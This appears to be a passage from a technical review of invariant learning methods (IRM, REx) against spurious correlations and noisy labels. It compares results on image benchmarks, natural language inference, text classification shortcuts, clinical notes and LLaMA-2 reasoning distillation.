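Suppose the network gives a probability of only 25% to the recorded label of a wrongly labelled image. If the network is slightly underconfident overall in that image's environment, $G_e$ is negative and the penalty discourages memorising the image. If the network is slightly overconfident, the penalty encourages memorising it, and if $G_e$ is zero the penalty has no effect. The penalty discourages a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Memorisation tends to create such a mismatch because it raises training accuracy, but larger network outputs can correct it.

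In practice, IRM can strongly resist memorising wrong labels. Qiao and Low trained convolutional networks on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise for 20,000 steps, four times as long as in their main runs. IRM and REx memorised few of the wrong labels, while ERM and GroupDRO memorised many. By contrast, Lin and colleagues' IRMv1 networks memorised many labels when trained on only 10,000 images. One possible reason is that Qiao and Low selected settings using data from the test distribution, which would rule out settings that led to harmful memorisation.

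### Noisy labels in real photographs

The advantage on Colored MNIST did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low used a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and measured accuracy on the worst group. In the versions marked "two environments", the rare groups were twice as common in one environment as in the other. In the rest, each group was its own environment. These are the results in per cent:

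| Dataset | Wrong labels added | ERM | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two environments | 0% | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Waterbirds, two environments | 10% | 64.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 |
| Waterbirds, four groups | 0% | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Waterbirds, four groups | 10% | 61.4 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CelebA, two environments | 0% | 71.7 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
| CelebA, two environments | 10% | 65.4 | 62.4 | 69.9 |
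| CelebA, four groups | 0% | 88.1 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| CelebA, four groups | 10% | 63.1 | 59.3 | 60.2 |

IRM scored below ERM on all four datasets with 10% label noise, which suggests that resistance to noise is not its main benefit. REx beat ERM on both two-environment versions with noise, by 2.0 and 4.5 points. On PACS with 25% noise, ERM scored 74.5%, REx 73.5% and IRM 71.0%. The most accurate method on the noisy datasets was Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and has no invariance penalty.

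Qiao and Low suggest several explanations. A pre-trained network needs fewer training steps, so it has less time to memorise labels. They saw less memorisation with every method even on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird about 95% of the time. The spurious feature may also be harder to learn than the invariant one. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to learn than hair colour. Finally, the two environments may be too similar. Qiao and Low report that their spurious correlations differ by less than 2 percentage points, although the group sizes in Waterbirds imply about 3. Both figures are well below the 10 points in Colored MNIST.

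Real environments may also differ in how noisy they are, and REx is known to handle such differences poorly. *RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the REx penalty to recommend products, treating views, cart additions and purchases as separate environments. A view is a much noisier sign of interest than a purchase, so the REx term would penalise even a correct model. The complete system beat earlier recommenders on three datasets, but it also aligns each user's representation across behaviours, so this comparison does not isolate the penalty's contribution.

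### Natural language inference

Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, about 110 million, on up to 549,000 sentence pairs. The task was to judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They started with an artificial spurious word, then used two natural biases. One was wording in the hypothesis that gives away the label, such as "not" in contradictions. The other was word overlap between the sentences, which tends to indicate that the premise supports the hypothesis.

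Natural biases don't come with ready-made environments. The researchers therefore trained a separate model that saw only the biased feature and used its predictions to sort the examples. If the model was unsure, the example counted as unbiased. If it was confident, the example was aligned when the prediction was right and misaligned when it was wrong. An environment with $m$ aligned, $n$ misaligned and $k$ unbiased examples then has

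$$\text{strength} = \frac{m}{m+n}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{m+n}{m+n+k}$$

The two training environments had strengths of 0.7 and 0.9. These are the scores in per cent on test examples where the bias points to the wrong answer:

| Spurious feature | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial word | 79.2 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 0.7 |
| Wording of the hypothesis | 62.6 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 2.3 |
| Word overlap (F1 score) | 62.7 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 3.9 |

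A model trained without the artificial word scored 88.9%, so IRM closed less than half the gap. ERM did fairly well because the real content of the sentences predicted the label better (about 90%) than the added word did (80%), whereas on Colored MNIST shape is a weaker cue than colour. For the natural biases, the differences between methods are about as large as the variation between runs. Part of the remaining error may also come from the examples, since human annotators agreed less often on the misaligned ones.

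As the bias became stronger, ERM lost accuracy faster than IRM. IRM improved as the bias became more common, though in the artificial case it overtook ERM only at high prevalence. The form of the IRMv1 penalty may explain why prevalence matters. The penalty squares an average derivative, and the biased feature's contribution to that average is proportional to the share of examples that contain it. At the 52% prevalence of word overlap, the penalty would be about a quarter of what it would be if every example were biased. This also helps explain why IRM beat ERM on word overlap only with the largest training set, since sampling noise can more easily obscure a weaker penalty.

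Some runs on smaller datasets collapsed, with accuracy near chance even on the training data. Researchers can detect this failure without test data, which they can't do when a network fits its training data but relies on the bias.

The IRM models' success on one bias did not extend to others. They did no better than ERM on one separate challenge set and worse on a second, HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap and similar shortcuts.

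### Shortcuts in text classification

Experiments with a simpler trainable model produced much larger gains. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, kept a language model called DistilBERT fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 output features. They compared three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

- The label determines the shortcut. They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the", with the choice depending on the label.
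- A hidden common cause influences both the label and the inserted word.
- Selection creates the correlation. For example, they kept mostly helpful book reviews with high star ratings and unhelpful ones with low ratings.

In the test data, the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for ERM and then IRM:

| Source of the shortcut | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
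|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM won in all nine cases, though it scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. A linear classifier with 768 features cannot memorise tens of thousands of noisily labelled texts, so these experiments show how IRM performs when memorisation is largely impossible. They don't test whether it still works when a large network is trained.

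Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight by its accuracy on shifted test data, which may make IRM look better than it is. The choice matters little for most of the shortcuts that came from the label or from selection, where every weight they tried usually beat ERM by a wide margin. They describe IRM as consistently ahead in this search, but their figures show ERM ahead at every weight, noise level and dataset for the shortcut that came from a hidden common cause. This also conflicts with the results in the table above.

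They also used a natural shortcut, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. The person's gender matched the one typical of their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, such as physician and nurse, where the text contains fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

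### When a penalty reverses a shortcut

The language model had already learned associations with some shortcuts before IRM training began. Grunenwald and colleagues placed actors' names in 5% of film reviews in training, with Morgan Freeman indicating a positive review and Adam Sandler a negative one. The names matched the label every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The last two columns give the points of accuracy lost when a test review contained the misleading name:

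| Method | Penalty weight | Overall test accuracy (%) | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM | 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM | 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM | 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM | 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At the strongest penalty, Adam Sandler's name made the classifier more accurate on positive reviews, which reverses the association in the training data. Morgan Freeman's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews, so both names pushed predictions towards "positive". The average accuracy loss fell to 4.9 points only because the two effects partly cancelled, so the average makes the classifier look more invariant than it is.

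Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT's existing associations with the two names differ in strength, so one penalty weight suppresses them at different rates. The form of IRMv1 may also contribute, because it uses only one average derivative per environment, in which opposite errors can cancel. A weight of 75 almost removed the effect on positive reviews but left more than half of ERM's loss on negative ones, and no single weight removed both.

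### Fine-tuned language models

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained all of BERT on much smaller datasets. Their problem is a change in how the source of a text relates to its label. One hospital may contribute many notes about drug abuse to the training data and few later on. In training, the label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this. These are the worst-group accuracies in per cent:

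| Task | ERM | IRM | Balanced by discarding examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Deaths in hospital | 37 | 40 | 47 |
| Hate speech | 51 | 51 | 61 |

The datasets held between about 1,700 and 7,000 texts, so BERT had more than 10,000 weights per text. This seems an ideal setting for overfitting. IRM's gains of 0 to 3 points are within the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues selected models using data similar to the training data, so their comparison is stricter than Grunenwald and colleagues'.

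However, IRM could fail here without any memorisation. The environments are the sources, and the label is common in one and rare in the other. A model could therefore satisfy the IRM constraint just by recognising the source, as with Guo and colleagues' images. Discarding examples until source and label are unrelated means the source no longer helps predict the label, which is consistent with the better results from this approach.

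The largest model in these comparisons is LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, taught it to reproduce a stronger model's reasoning. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with about 83 million weights. Their own method trains on problems with the same logical structure rewritten for mathematics, medicine, law and science, and suppresses updates on which these versions disagree. The last column below removes that suppression and simply averages the updates. Scores are accuracies in per cent on unfamiliar kinds of problem:

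| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | REx | Averaged updates, four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARB | 65.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 70.4 |
| ReClor | 70.3 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 78.4 |

With a fourth benchmark included, IRM's average gain over ERM is 3.0 points and REx's is 3.5. But averaging the updates, with no invariance penalty, scored about 6 points higher than IRM. The penalty did worse than averaging if IRM trained on the same four-subject data, and the data may explain IRM's gain if ERM trained on less varied data than IRM. Either way, these scores are weak evidence that the penalty itself helped. IRM also took 3.8 hours per pass through the data, compared with 2.3 for ERM.

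None of these language-model experiments includes BIRM or SparseIRM, and none involves reward models, which score another model's answers. The independent tests of BIRM and SparseIRM on photographs used ordinary image networks and found that both performed about as well as ERM. BIRM would take fewer resources to test on a language model, because it needs a distribution only over the classifier, or over a single number in its simplest form. SparseIRM needs a probability for every weight it might remove, which would mean about 83 million probabilities for the LoRA matrices alone.
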